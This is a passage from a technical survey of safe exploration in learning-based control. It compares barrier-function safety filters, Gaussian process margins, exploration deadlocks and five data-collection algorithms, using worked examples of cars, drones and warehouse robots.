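The ratio and the eigenvalue test apply to a model that the program already has. A designer may want to know beforehand how accurate the model must be. Mestres and Cortes (2023), in *Feasibility and Regularity Analysis of Safe Stabilizing Controllers under Uncertainty*, give an answer for GP models. Suppose that on the real system some action of size at most B satisfies the barrier condition with a surplus of s. The tightened condition then has a solution, at the GP's confidence level, if the largest singular value of G, the square root of the GP's covariance matrix, is below

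s / (2β√(1 + B²)).

With s = 1, B = 2 and β = 2, the limit is about 0.11. The factor of 2 is there because the GP may underestimate the effect of the safe action by a full margin, and the filter then subtracts another margin from that estimate.

A barrier function that is only just valid is a poor basis for learning. If the best action satisfies the original condition with no surplus, the bound on tolerable uncertainty is zero. A designer also has to know s and B for the real system, or at least bound them, before having an accurate model of it.

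Mestres and Cortes also consider controllers that must satisfy both a barrier condition and a stability condition. Even if each condition can be satisfied alone, there may be no action that satisfies both. Castañeda and colleagues avoid this conflict by letting their program relax the stability condition, so only the barrier condition can make the program infeasible.

Running tests like these before the solver can also save time, because a solver may take as long to discover that a program has no solution as to find one. Mestres, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Feasibility Analysis and Regularity Characterization of Distributionally Robust Safe Stabilizing Controllers*, developed one necessary and two sufficient conditions for models with unknown parameters, and found that checking them was much faster than running the solver. When a sufficient condition fails, some action may still satisfy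 the tightened condition, but the failure is a good reason to collect more data or to avoid that part of the state space.

### Relaxing the condition with slack

When no action satisfies the tightened condition, the controller must still act. The simplest remedy is the slack variable that Cheng and colleagues use, which always yields an action but may let the system leave the safe set.

The form of the slack penalty affects whether the program satisfies the condition when a safe action exists. Suppose the policy proposes u = 0, the condition requires u ≥ 1, and the program minimizes u² plus the penalty. With a linear penalty of 100 times the slack, the program returns exactly 1. With a penalty of 100 times the squared slack, it returns about 0.99, which slightly violates the condition. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that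 a quadratic penalty generally leaves some slack at any finite weight when the constraint is active. Positive slack therefore doesn't prove that the robot had no safe action.

Slack can do more harm when the margin grows with the action. In the scalar example with v = −1 and an action margin of 1.2, the program chooses u = 0.63, the action with the smallest violation. If the prediction is correct, the robot needed u = 1, which a filter with no margin would have chosen. If the program adds the two margins, as Lederer and colleagues do, the smallest violation is at u = 0, so a car with this much uncertainty about its brakes would not brake.

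The filter of Cheng and colleagues does not have this problem, because its margin is the same for every action. A stronger correction always reduces the predicted violation, so the filter can increase the correction until the condition holds or the motors reach their limits. A designer who adds slack to an action-dependent margin should use a different rule when λ is positive, such as falling back on the mean prediction or a fixed emergency action.

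*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) criticizes the ad hoc choice of slack penalties and warns that slack may conceal systematic model error. Solving the program again without the margin can help identify the cause of the failure. If an action now passes, the margin caused the failure and more data may help. If no action passes, the likely causes are weak motors, an invalid barrier function or a wrong mean prediction.

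### Switching to a backup

A backup controller takes over when the main program has no solution. *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (2023) uses one when the safety and stability constraints conflict. The backup drops the stability constraints to focus on safety. This reduces performance, and it resolves the conflict only if the safety constraints can all be satisfied together. If they cannot, the backup cannot guarantee safety, because its program also contains slack variables.

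A stronger form of backup is planned before it is needed. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes a filter that accepts an action only if it can find a sequence of later actions that leads to a known safe set. If it cannot find a new plan at the next step, it carries out the rest of the old one. For the warehouse robot, the plan might be to drive forward for one second and then brake to a standstill over the next four. If the filter finds no new plan after the first second, the robot brakes as planned.

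This solves the lack of an action as long as the old plan is still safe. With a learned model, the plan must therefore allow for prediction errors at every remaining step, and these can accumulate. Planning also takes more computation. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that a barrier filter has a single one-step constraint, whereas a planning filter must solve a non-convex problem if the dynamics are nonlinear. Model predictive shielding reduces the computation by simulating one fixed backup policy instead of searching for a plan.

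Backups can also make a robot too cautious. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such methods and finds that they share the weakness of assessing the main policy by whether the backup manoeuvre would work after it. Suppose a robot is about to steer around a pillar and its backup is to brake in a straight line. There may be a moment when it can no longer stop in time, and the filter will then reject the route even though the policy would have steered past safely.

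### Stopping and penalizing the policy

Some systems have an action that ends the danger at once, such as cutting the power to a robot arm that locks in place without it. MASE, an algorithm from *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), adds such an emergency stop to the agent's actions. If an action leads to a state where no safe action is available, the agent uses the stop and receives a large penalty for the action that led there, so it can learn to avoid such states.

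The method needs a stop that is safe in every state the agent may reach. A warehouse robot may have one if it drives slowly, but an aircraft does not, and neither does a car in fast traffic. Stops also interrupt learning, and many may be unnecessary. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that early in training, while the uncertainty estimates are still loose, the agent is likely to stop even where viable actions remain. It is then penalized for these unnecessary stops and may learn to avoid safe states where the model has little data.

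## How margins can block the data that would shrink them

An agent that learns to avoid states where its model has little data will never collect the missing data. A margin can have the same effect, even without a penalty for visiting those states. If the model is very uncertain about an action, the margin is large and the tightened condition rejects the action. This creates an exploration deadlock, in which the robot never takes the action and so never collects the data that would shrink the margin.

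A large margin does not always lead to a deadlock. For example, the warehouse robot with an uncertain floor and uncertain wheels may drive at up to 1.62 metres per second when it is 10 metres from the wall. If it drives at that speed once, measures the result almost without noise and finds the prediction correct, the limit rises to about 1.96. Doing the same at 0.5 metres per second instead would raise the limit to 1.77. The limit rises because driving at a permitted speed provides information about slightly faster speeds. A deadlock occurs only if the permitted actions provide almost no information about the forbidden ones, or if the controller never takes the informative actions.

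It can take three forms:

- The robot never enters some region of states. It may have driven only on concrete, for example, while the margin keeps it off the carpet.
- The robot visits a state often but never tries some direction of action there, such as braking.
- A run halts because no action passes, and the program has no way to collect data at the state where it needs them.

A halt need not be permanent if the program keeps the data from the halted run, as in the seven-episode cruise control experiment. If it restarts with only the data it had before that run, it will halt in the same place.

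### A car that never practises braking

Castañeda and colleagues (2022) explain how an action can remain untried. While the vehicle ahead is far away, the barrier condition does not restrict the car, so the controller only tracks its target speed, and all the data come from actions that serve this goal. When the gap closes and the car has to brake, the model's predictions about braking may still be very uncertain. The filter would have permitted some braking earlier, but the controller did not try it because tracking the target speed did not require it.

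A calculation with the heavy car shows how little the driving data help. Let u be the wheel force in kilonewtons (kN) and write the residual as a + bu, with independent GP priors on a and b. Their standard deviations are s_a = 1 metre per second and s_b = 0.6 metres per second per kN. Holding 24 metres per second against the rolling resistance takes a steady force u₀ of 0.53 kN. After N measurements at this force and speed, with noise of variance σₙ², the variance of b is

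s_b² − u₀²s_b⁴ / (s_a² + u₀²s_b² + σₙ²/N).

As N grows, this approaches 0.33, barely below the prior value of 0.36. With a noise level of 0.1, the standard deviations are:

| Data | Prediction at 0.53 kN forward | Effect of each kN | Prediction at 10 kN of braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 0.60 | 6.08 |
| 1 measurement at 0.53 kN | 0.10 | 0.57 | 6.02 |
| 100 measurements at 0.53 kN | 0.01 | 0.57 | 6.02 |
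| 100 measurements, half at 0.03 kN and half at 1.03 kN | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

The steady measurements determine the sum a + 0.53b almost perfectly but hardly separate a from b. In the nominal model, each kN of braking raises dh/dt by 1.09 metres per second, and the data lower this estimate only to 1.04. With β = 2, the margin grows by at least 1.14 per kN, which is more than the estimated gain. Once the car needs to brake, no braking force passes the check, because the model's uncertainty still includes the possibility that braking speeds the car up.

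The last row shows that the car could have avoided this without braking. Varying the force by half a kilonewton changes the car's acceleration by only about 0.15 metres per second squared. The result carries over to braking because the model assumes that one straight line describes both forward and backward forces. But real cars have separate engines and brakes. If the model uses a separate kernel for each, engine data leave the variance for the brakes unchanged, however much the driver varies the throttle.

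Simulations by Castañeda and colleagues fit this explanation. The controller that started with no data and took measurements only at regular intervals became unsafe. With a prior dataset that covered braking, their method kept the car safe and never needed an extra braking measurement. These are single simulated runs, but they suggest that the missing data caused the failure.

### What the learning policy adds

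A reinforcement learning policy determines which states the data come from, and it tends to visit states with high reward. Early in training its actions vary a lot, which helps the model separate the effect of the action from the drift. As the policy converges, its actions vary less.

The number of measurements needed to estimate b to a given precision grows with the inverse square of the variation in force. When the force varies by 0.5 kN either way, 100 measurements bring the standard deviation of b down to 0.02. With a variation of 0.01 kN, the same precision takes 250,000 measurements, or about 83 minutes at 50 per second. A deterministic policy with no added noise always takes the same action in the same state, so the model can separate a from b only by comparing neighbouring states in which the policy acts differently. This works only if a and b change slowly between those states. Kushwaha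 and Biron's drone data had a similar weakness, which led their model to get the sign of one motor's effect wrong.

The filter can remove the remaining variation from the dataset by mapping many different unsafe proposals to the same action. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* cites earlier reports that a policy that doesn't account for its filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions. With a filter that learns, such a policy would fill the dataset with nearly identical actions.

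But those actions lie at the edge of the permitted range, where a measurement raised the limit the most in the warehouse example. A policy penalized for every correction will tend to stay away from the edge. These penalties help the policy learn, but they may make the margin shrink more slowly. Nobody seems to have tested this trade-off.

### When the rejection is correct

Some data cannot be gathered safely, and a filter should block attempts to collect them. A deadlock is avoidable only if safe actions could provide the missing information. The car's deadlock was avoidable because it could have varied its force or braked gently while the road ahead was clear. A robot at the top of an unfamiliar ramp may have no such option. If the available information leaves open the possibility that the ramp would tip the robot over, and no measurement from level ground could rule this out, the filter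 should reject the ramp even if it is in fact harmless.

How much the robot can learn from its data depends on what it assumes about the dynamics. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study a model that lists every possible next state for each state and action. Their feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs from which the robot can continue safely whichever of those next states occurs. They prove that new data can enlarge the largest such zone only by ruling out some next state for a pair outside it. But the robot can safely collect data only inside the zone. Without assuming some form of continuity, it can't use those data to rule out anything outside, because the dynamics could change completely just beyond the edge.

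Yang and colleagues assume a Lipschitz constant, so similar state-action pairs must lead to similar next states. Their method explores the whole zone, removes every next state it can show is inconsistent with the data, computes a larger zone and repeats. Eventually neither the zone nor the model changes. The zone may still be smaller than the truly safe one, but expanding it further would require stronger assumptions.

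Knowledge about one part of the dynamics can also make data about another part more useful. If the designer of the cruise controller knew the drift to within a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 1, the same 100 steady measurements would reduce the uncertainty about the effect of each kN from 0.6 to 0.09, and the filter could then brake. Knowing a minimum strength for the brakes would help even without data. If each kN of braking raises dh/dt by at least 0.3, a large enough force always passes the check. Lederer and colleagues assume that the action's strength has a positive lower bound, which they consider reasonable for mechanical systems because the strength is related to inertia. They use this assumption to keep the barrier function valid, not to reduce the margin.

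Smoothness is not always enough, because the safe policies can form separate groups with unsafe policies between them, as Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*. A robot might be able to stop before a ditch or jump it at full speed, but fall in at any speed in between. It can't work up to the jump through a series of safe attempts, so Prajapat and colleagues limit their guarantee to policies connected to those already known to be safe.

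Exploration may also stop because it has finished. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) proves that if its algorithm's safe set stays the same for long enough, the uncertainty has fallen below a chosen tolerance at every safe point whose measurement could still enlarge the set. If a stalled program still has high uncertainty at such points, it has not finished exploring.

A run may halt in a state from which no controller could recover. In an example from *On the Degree of Safety* (2026), no action satisfied the barrier condition, and changing one of the condition's parameters from 4 to 8 brought permitted actions back only temporarily. Even maximum braking from the beginning could not keep the system safe, so more data would not have helped either. The paper recommends checking whether the safe set contains such states before adjusting the condition.

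### Measured cases of stalled exploration

The clearest measurements come from Yang and colleagues, who compared the zone their method explored with the largest zone that is safe under the true dynamics. They tested a point mass controlled through its acceleration and a pendulum, both with small grids of states and actions.

| Task | Assumption | Safe zone explored (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Point mass | Lipschitz constant 1.73 (the true value) | 100 |
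| Point mass | Lipschitz constant 1.90 | 100 |
| Point mass | Lipschitz constant 2.00 | 1.08 |
| Point mass | Lipschitz constant 2.50 | 0.84 |
| Point mass | True constant, smaller region known at the start | 0.44 |
| Pendulum | Default settings | 52.05 |
| Pendulum | Constant for the action raised from 2 to 3 | 9.88 |

A constant that is too high is safe, but here an overestimate of 16 per cent stopped exploration almost completely. The drop is probably so sudden because of the grid. States can only be whole numbers, so a measurement at a neighbouring point rules out a next state 2 units away if the constant is 1.90 but not if it is 2.00. On a finer grid, exploration might decline more gradually.

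For the pendulum, raising the constant for the state from 3 to 4 changed nothing, while raising the one for the action cut the explored share by four fifths. Generalizing from tried to untried actions therefore mattered more in that task than generalizing across states. Some of the pendulum's unexplored zone may have been explorable, because the method uses a shortcut that can miss inconsistent next states. Yang and colleagues also let the program start from any state and measure every state-action pair in the zone. A real robot following a policy would usually collect much less data.

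A strict safety requirement can keep an explorer out of a region. In a grid world from *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), an explorer that had to be certain it could return never moved east, although the exploration bonuses were much higher there. It did move east when the required probability of being able to return was lower.

Simulations with barrier conditions can also have periods when no action is permitted. The cruise controller in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* started without a model of the car, and its filter often permitted no action during the first six seconds. A simulated drone had the same problem for about two seconds. Both recovered because the program took exploratory actions that had not passed the test. A program that stopped instead would have collected no further data.

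None of these experiments shows a converging reinforcement learning policy causing a deadlock. The cruise controllers followed fixed objectives, and Yang and colleagues explored exhaustively. The mechanism follows from the regression formulas, but how often it stops real training runs is unknown. Finding out would require recording the margin for untried actions as the policy converges and comparing it with the margin in a run where the policy keeps varying its actions.

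## Collecting data in time to keep a safe action available

A controller can avoid an exploration deadlock by deliberately taking informative actions while it still has time. Three algorithms do this for barrier conditions with Gaussian process (GP) models. Two take test actions before the filter runs out of permitted actions, and the third waits until none are left and then explores as fast as it can. Another family of methods plans each experiment in advance and carries it out only if it is safe under every model that fits the data.

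### Braking before it is necessary

Castañeda and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, monitor the eigenvalue λ, which is negative when some direction of action raises h faster than it raises the margin. At every step the program does the following:

1. It computes λ at the current state.
2. If λ is below a threshold slightly under zero, the safety filter chooses the action as usual.
3. Otherwise, the program acts along the eigenvector for λ, in the sense that the model expects to raise h, and hard enough to satisfy the tightened barrier condition.
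4. It adds the result to the GP's data after every such forced action, and also at regular intervals.

For a car, the forced action is a short spell of braking, even on a clear road. Without data on the heavy car from the previous section, the model predicts that each kilonewton (kN) of braking raises dh/dt by 1.09 metres per second, but the margin grows by 1.20, so braking harder never helps to pass the test. After a single measurement at 3 kN, which slows this car by less than 1 metre per second squared, the predicted rise per kN is 0.68 and the margin grows by only 0.58, so a large enough force passes.

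The theorem states that the safe set is forward invariant with probability at least 1 − δ. Besides the usual bound on the residual's norm, it makes five assumptions:

- The barrier function h is valid for the real system.
- λ is negative at the start.
- The action affects h in every state, and the GP's estimate of this effect never becomes zero.
- After a forced action, the new estimate of the effect is not perpendicular to the direction the program has just tried.
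- The nominal model, the GP's predictions and the other functions in the program are twice continuously differentiable.

The heavy car violates the second assumption, so the theorem would not cover the first time it brakes. The car would need a better nominal model or a few earlier measurements near the starting state for the theorem to cover it. Nobody can check the third and fourth assumptions in advance, because they concern estimates that the GP will produce during the run.

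The proof relies on λ changing continuously between measurements, so that it reaches the threshold before zero. A forced action then lowers λ again, because a very large action leaves almost no uncertainty in that direction. Castañeda and colleagues say that an equivalent argument covers the measurements at regular intervals, but the actions taken at those times need not be large or point in the safe direction. Suppose the estimated effect of each kN is 1.09 and the margin is 1.08. One measurement at a steady 0.53 kN, with a drift error of 0.3 metres per second, would change them to 1.01 and 1.04. This would make λ positive, and the next forced action might then fail the test.

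In the simulation, the car started 100 metres behind the one in front, at 20 metres per second and with no data. λ approached zero several times while the gap was still wide, and the car braked each time. It stayed safe when the gap closed, unlike the controller that took measurements only at regular intervals. Castañeda and colleagues acknowledge that the occasional braking clearly harms performance.

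### Exploring after the permitted actions run out

Capone and colleagues let the filter run out of permitted actions. When that happens, their program chooses the action with the highest optimistic estimate of dh/dt, which is the GP's prediction plus the margin instead of minus it. The idea comes from bandit problems, where a program must find the best of many options by trying them. If the optimistic estimate is right, h rises. Otherwise, the measurement lowers the estimate and the program tries something else.

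This rule guarantees that every measurement is informative. Capone and colleagues assume that some action always satisfies the true barrier condition with a surplus of at least s. If the GP's error bound holds, the chosen action's optimistic estimate is at least as high as the true value for the best action, so it exceeds the required value by at least s. No action passes, so the chosen action's pessimistic estimate is below the required value. The two estimates therefore differ by more than s. This difference is twice the margin, so the margin is larger than s/2.

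A GP cannot remain that uncertain forever. Its multiplier β and the total information that the measurements can provide each grow no faster than a power of the logarithm of the number of measurements. The number of measurements eventually outgrows any such power, so an action must pass after some finite number M of exploratory measurements.

The program has to collect these M measurements before the system reaches the edge of the safe set. If S is the steepest slope of h and V is the fastest the state can change, h falls by at most SV per second. The edge is then at least h/(SV) seconds away, so the program takes a measurement every

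h / (S V M) seconds.

If the permitted actions run out ten times closer to the edge, the program has to measure ten times as often.

The published formula for M gives too small a value. Its proof uses a result about the sum of the variances to bound the sum of the standard deviations, and it replaces M with a power of M without converting back at the end. With both steps corrected, the proof requires M to exceed a constant times (ln M)^(2(n+m+1)), for n state variables and m actions. If that constant were 1, M would be about 24 million for the warehouse robot, which has one state variable and one action. If the robot were four seconds from the edge, it would have to take 6 million measurements per second. For a car with two state variables, M would be about 210 billion.

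The proof requires these figures, but the actual need may be far smaller. Capone and colleagues call their own formula potentially very conservative. In their simulations, they use a fixed interval of 10 microseconds, or 100,000 measurements per second, instead of the formula.

At this rate, h stayed above zero throughout a 100-second cruise control run and a 50-second drone run. Most exploration happened in roughly the first six seconds for the car and the first two for the drone. The car's program started without a dynamics model, while the drone's started with the relation between position and velocity and learned the rest, including how the ground affects thrust. The drone's program had two barrier functions, one for altitude and one for position, and alternated between them when exploring.

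The exploratory actions can be violent, which is easy to overlook because the interval is so short. The optimistic estimate is a linear function of the action plus the length of a vector, so it is always largest at an extreme point of the permitted range. With a single control input, the program therefore tests full throttle or full braking, and without a model it cannot determine which is safer.

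The drone's thrust limit corresponds to an acceleration of 15,000 metres per second squared, about 1,500 times gravity. Full thrust changes the drone's speed by 0.15 metres per second over 10 microseconds, but would change it by 300 metres per second over a single step at 50 control steps per second. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on a real drone.

Another test compared the optimistic rule with random actions from 100 starting states at a range of sampling rates. Both methods failed at low sampling rates, but the optimistic rule failed less often and needed less data. These results support using the optimistic rule to choose actions and confirm that the method depends on fast sampling.

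### Calculating how large the test action must be

Lederer and colleagues calculate in advance how strong a test action must be, using a known minimum g_min for the action's strength. Their program monitors the ratio of the estimated strength to its margin, and this ratio must stay above 1. In their tests, the program takes a measurement when the ratio falls to 1.2, meant to raise it to at least 1.7.

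If the filter's own action is already strong enough for this purpose, the program uses it. Otherwise it increases the action in the safe direction, so the action still passes the test. The required size follows from the GP's variance after one measurement. To guarantee a ratio of R, the action u must satisfy

u² ≥ (s_f² + σₙ²) [(1 + R)²β²/g_min² − 1/s_g²],

where s_f and s_g are the prior standard deviations of the drift and the strength, and σₙ is that of the noise. If the bracket is negative, the prior is already precise enough and the program doesn't need a test action.

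Lederer and colleagues use R where they should use 1 + R. With their settings, the proof therefore guarantees a ratio of only 0.7 after a measurement, below the required 1. Using 1 + R corrects this but makes the test action larger.

For the heavy car, suppose the designer knows that each kN of braking raises dh/dt by at least 0.3 metres per second. The corrected formula with R = 1.7 then requires 18 kN, which would decelerate the car at 5.5 metres per second squared. With the car's actual brakes, about 5.5 kN would be enough. The required force is higher because the formula has to work for the weakest brakes the designer allows for, and it does not use any data the program already has.

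The gap between 1.2 and 1.7 also prevents Zeno behaviour, in which a rule triggers infinitely many times in a finite time. If the ratio can change by at most 10 per second, at least 0.05 seconds must pass between measurements.

A computer holds each action for a short interval T, while the state keeps changing. Lederer and colleagues therefore tighten the barrier condition by a further amount proportional to T. They also take a measurement as soon as the ratio falls to 1.7, so that it cannot drop below 1.2 before the next check. The proof for this version requires a limit on the action, because a stronger action changes the state more between checks. But the limit must be high enough to allow both the test action and any correction the filter may need.

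They simulated a car in which the same wheel force had up to three times as much effect at some speeds as at others. Starting from one data point, the continuous version drove the car almost exactly as a controller with the true equations did. It used 116 measurements and stopped taking them after about 13 seconds, when the car had nearly settled behind the one in front.

With T = 0.01 seconds, the program took 77 measurements and the car stayed safe but drove more cautiously. It never reached its target speed, even with a clear road ahead, because the extra tightening turned some test actions from acceleration into braking. With T = 0.0001 seconds, this effect almost disappeared. The action limit was 20,000 newtons, which would decelerate this car at 12 to 36 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can manage.

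The safety guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ for each interval between measurements, so over N intervals the probability is at least 1 − Nδ. The tests used δ = 0.01. For 77 intervals this guarantees only that the chance of safety is at least 23 per cent, and for 116 it guarantees nothing. A much smaller δ would fix this and make the multiplier only slightly larger, because the multiplier grows with the square root of the logarithm of 1/δ.

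### Are the criticisms of the earlier algorithms fair?

Lederer and colleagues criticize earlier methods that may need arbitrarily large actions and cannot exclude Zeno behaviour. Both criticisms apply to the algorithm of Castañeda and colleagues. Its proof lets the forced action grow as large as necessary and does not ensure that λ stays away from the threshold for a minimum time after a measurement. A real computer cannot trigger measurements infinitely often in finite time, so the continuous-time guarantee does not carry over to it.

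Bounding the action improves the theory, but the bounded action can still be too large to carry out. If the formula requires 18 kN of braking force and a car's brakes can deliver only 10 kN, the guarantee doesn't hold for that car. The bound also depends on knowing the direction and minimum strength of the action's effect, while the method of Castañeda and colleagues requires neither.

The other criticism is that a method can perform arbitrarily badly during long periods of data collection. This criticism applies to Capone and colleagues' algorithm, which ignores the driver's or policy's goal while it explores and tends to choose extreme actions. But it explores only when no action passes, and in the cruise control test it didn't need to explore after the first few seconds. The algorithms that act early can interrupt ordinary driving at any time. In Lederer and colleagues' sampled version,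 those interruptions helped keep the car below its target speed for the whole run.

### Plans that are safe under every plausible model

A barrier filter checks only one step ahead, so it cannot predict whether a detour to collect data will end safely. Prajapat and colleagues replace the barrier condition with a planner that directly enforces limits on the states and actions. As in the planning filter described earlier, every plan must end in a known safe set, where a backup controller can keep the system indefinitely.

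A model is plausible if it stays within the GP's error bounds. The planner accepts a plan only if, under every plausible model, the plan respects the limits and returns to the safe set. Among these plans, it looks for one that, under at least one plausible model, would visit a state and action with high uncertainty. For example, the warehouse robot might plan a short trip onto an unfamiliar carpet if it could get back safely for every amount of grip consistent with its data.

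Because its model is wrong, the robot may not reach the intended spot, but the trip is still useful. If the robot reaches the carpet, it measures the carpet's effect. If it ends up far from where the chosen model predicted, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the robot has collected data there.

Small errors also push the robot off course, so the planner has to aim for points whose uncertainty is well above the target accuracy. Suppose the target accuracy is 0.001, there is no noise, and deviations grow by 10 per cent per step over a 31-step plan. If uncertainty changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the theory requires the planned point to have an uncertainty of at least 0.183. The algorithm stops when no safe plan reaches such a point.

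Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system stays within its limits throughout and exploration ends after a finite number of plans. By then the planner can certify every policy that is safe with a small tolerance and connected to the policies already known to be safe. Noise limits how small the tolerance can be. The theorem assumes a known norm bound for the dynamics and a safe set that works for every plausible model and lets the controller steer the system between any two states inside it.

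Exploring everything is wasteful if the robot has only one task. The practical algorithm, SageDynX, compares the highest reward possible under any plausible model with the reward it can guarantee, and stops learning when the two are close enough. Until then, it explores where the data matter for the task. It replans after new measurements without going back to the safe set, though it always keeps a plan for returning. The final policy is provably close to optimal, provided that the dynamics inside the safe set are already known accurately.

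They also prove a lower bound on the number of samples that any such algorithm needs in the worst case. For the squared exponential kernel, this bound matches the number for SageDynX up to a power of a logarithm, but the gap can be large. With six state variables and a tolerance of 0.01, the logarithmic terms differ by a factor of about 900,000.

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated pendulum, a racing car with four state variables and a drone with six. On the car and the drone, its accumulated tracking error was about a tenth that of two alternatives, averaged over ten random seeds. One did no learning, and the other explored for 500 or 1,000 steps before starting the task. The researchers observed no violations in the car and drone experiments. Computing a control sequence for the car took 32 milliseconds on average on a computer with a graphics processor, within the car's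 60-millisecond time step.

However, the theorem's guarantee does not cover the experiments. The program checked each plan against 15 randomly drawn models for the car and the drone, and 50 for the pendulum, instead of all plausible ones. The theory allows a finite sample if the constraints are tightened to compensate, but the program did not tighten them. The car and drone models also had only 9 and 21 fixed features, so data from one place could quickly reduce the uncertainty everywhere else.

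### Experiments with whole control programs

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) chooses among complete control programs instead of single actions. A program might tell a robot to drive in one direction for three seconds, then in another for three seconds, then return. A few numbers describe each program, and the method assumes that programs with similar numbers lead to similar behaviour.

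The method starts with at least one program known to be safe. It runs a program many times from the same starting conditions and records how the states spread out, how often they are in the safe region, and how often the run ends where the robot can be reset. A kernel regression then predicts these results for untried programs.

A new program qualifies if the lower confidence limits on its safety and reset probabilities are high enough. The method then runs the qualifying program with the most uncertain prediction, and stops when this uncertainty falls below a tolerance. The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every program the method runs meets both requirements and exploration ends.

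The safety requirement applies to each moment separately, so it does not limit the share of runs that ever leave the safe region.

For sufficiently smooth dynamics, the theorem also requires the number of runs per program to grow at least as fast as the cube of the number of programs, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 1,000 programs, that would be a billion runs of each. The experiment tried 1,000 programs and estimated the safety of each from 200 simulated runs.

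The experiment used a point moving in a plane, with two position and two velocity variables and random gusts near one spot. With a permitted risk of 10 per cent, the method explored only a small part of the range of programs. Its predictions of safety probability, which runs from 0 to 1, had a mean squared error of 0.70 over the whole range, compared with 0.0023 without safety limits. The large error is probably less dangerous than it looks, because this kind of regression predicts a safety probability near zero for programs unlike those already tried. But the error does show how much a strict limit can restrict what the method learns.

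### Comparing the five methods

All five methods need some form of smoothness assumption, and for the GP methods a believable norm bound or prior. Their other requirements differ more:

| Method | Other prior knowledge | Limits on actions | Computation | Largest simulated system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castañeda and colleagues | Valid h and a usable direction at the start | None allowed in the proof | One SOCP per step | Car, 2 state variables |
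| Capone and colleagues | Valid h with a surplus, and the system's top speed | Allowed | SOCP or optimistic search, with up to 100,000 measurements per second | Drone, 9 variables for position, velocity and orientation |
| Lederer and colleagues | Valid h for a simpler linear system, and the action's direction and minimum strength | Allowed if high enough for test actions and corrections | One quadratic program per step | Car, 2 state variables |
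| Prajapat and colleagues | Safe set with a backup controller | Allowed | 32 milliseconds per plan for the car | Drone, 6 state variables |
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | One safe program that allows a reset | Part of the choice of programs | Under 32 minutes for a whole experiment | Point in a plane, 4 state variables |

The nine-variable drone is the largest system in the table, but its thrust limit and sampling rate were unrealistic. Prajapat and colleagues' six-variable drone is better evidence that safe exploration can be practical, even though the program checked only a sample of models. None of the five papers reports a test on hardware.

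None of them reports a run inside an ordinary reinforcement learning loop either, where a learning algorithm trains a policy while the method collects data. Prajapat and colleagues come closest. Their SageDynX maximizes a reward while learning the dynamics, so it is model-based reinforcement learning in the broad sense, but it computes its actions by planning and trains no policy network. Brogat-Motte and colleagues leave comparisons with safe reinforcement learning methods to future work.

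Castañeda and colleagues say their algorithm can filter any controller whose output is a twice continuously differentiable function of the state. This excludes ReLU policy networks, whose outputs have kinks, and policies that sample their actions at random. Lederer and colleagues only require that the output not change too fast with the state, so a deterministic ReLU policy would qualify.

This kind of trigger could be especially useful late in training, when a converging policy hardly varies its actions. But the forced actions would interrupt the policy and probably lower its reward.
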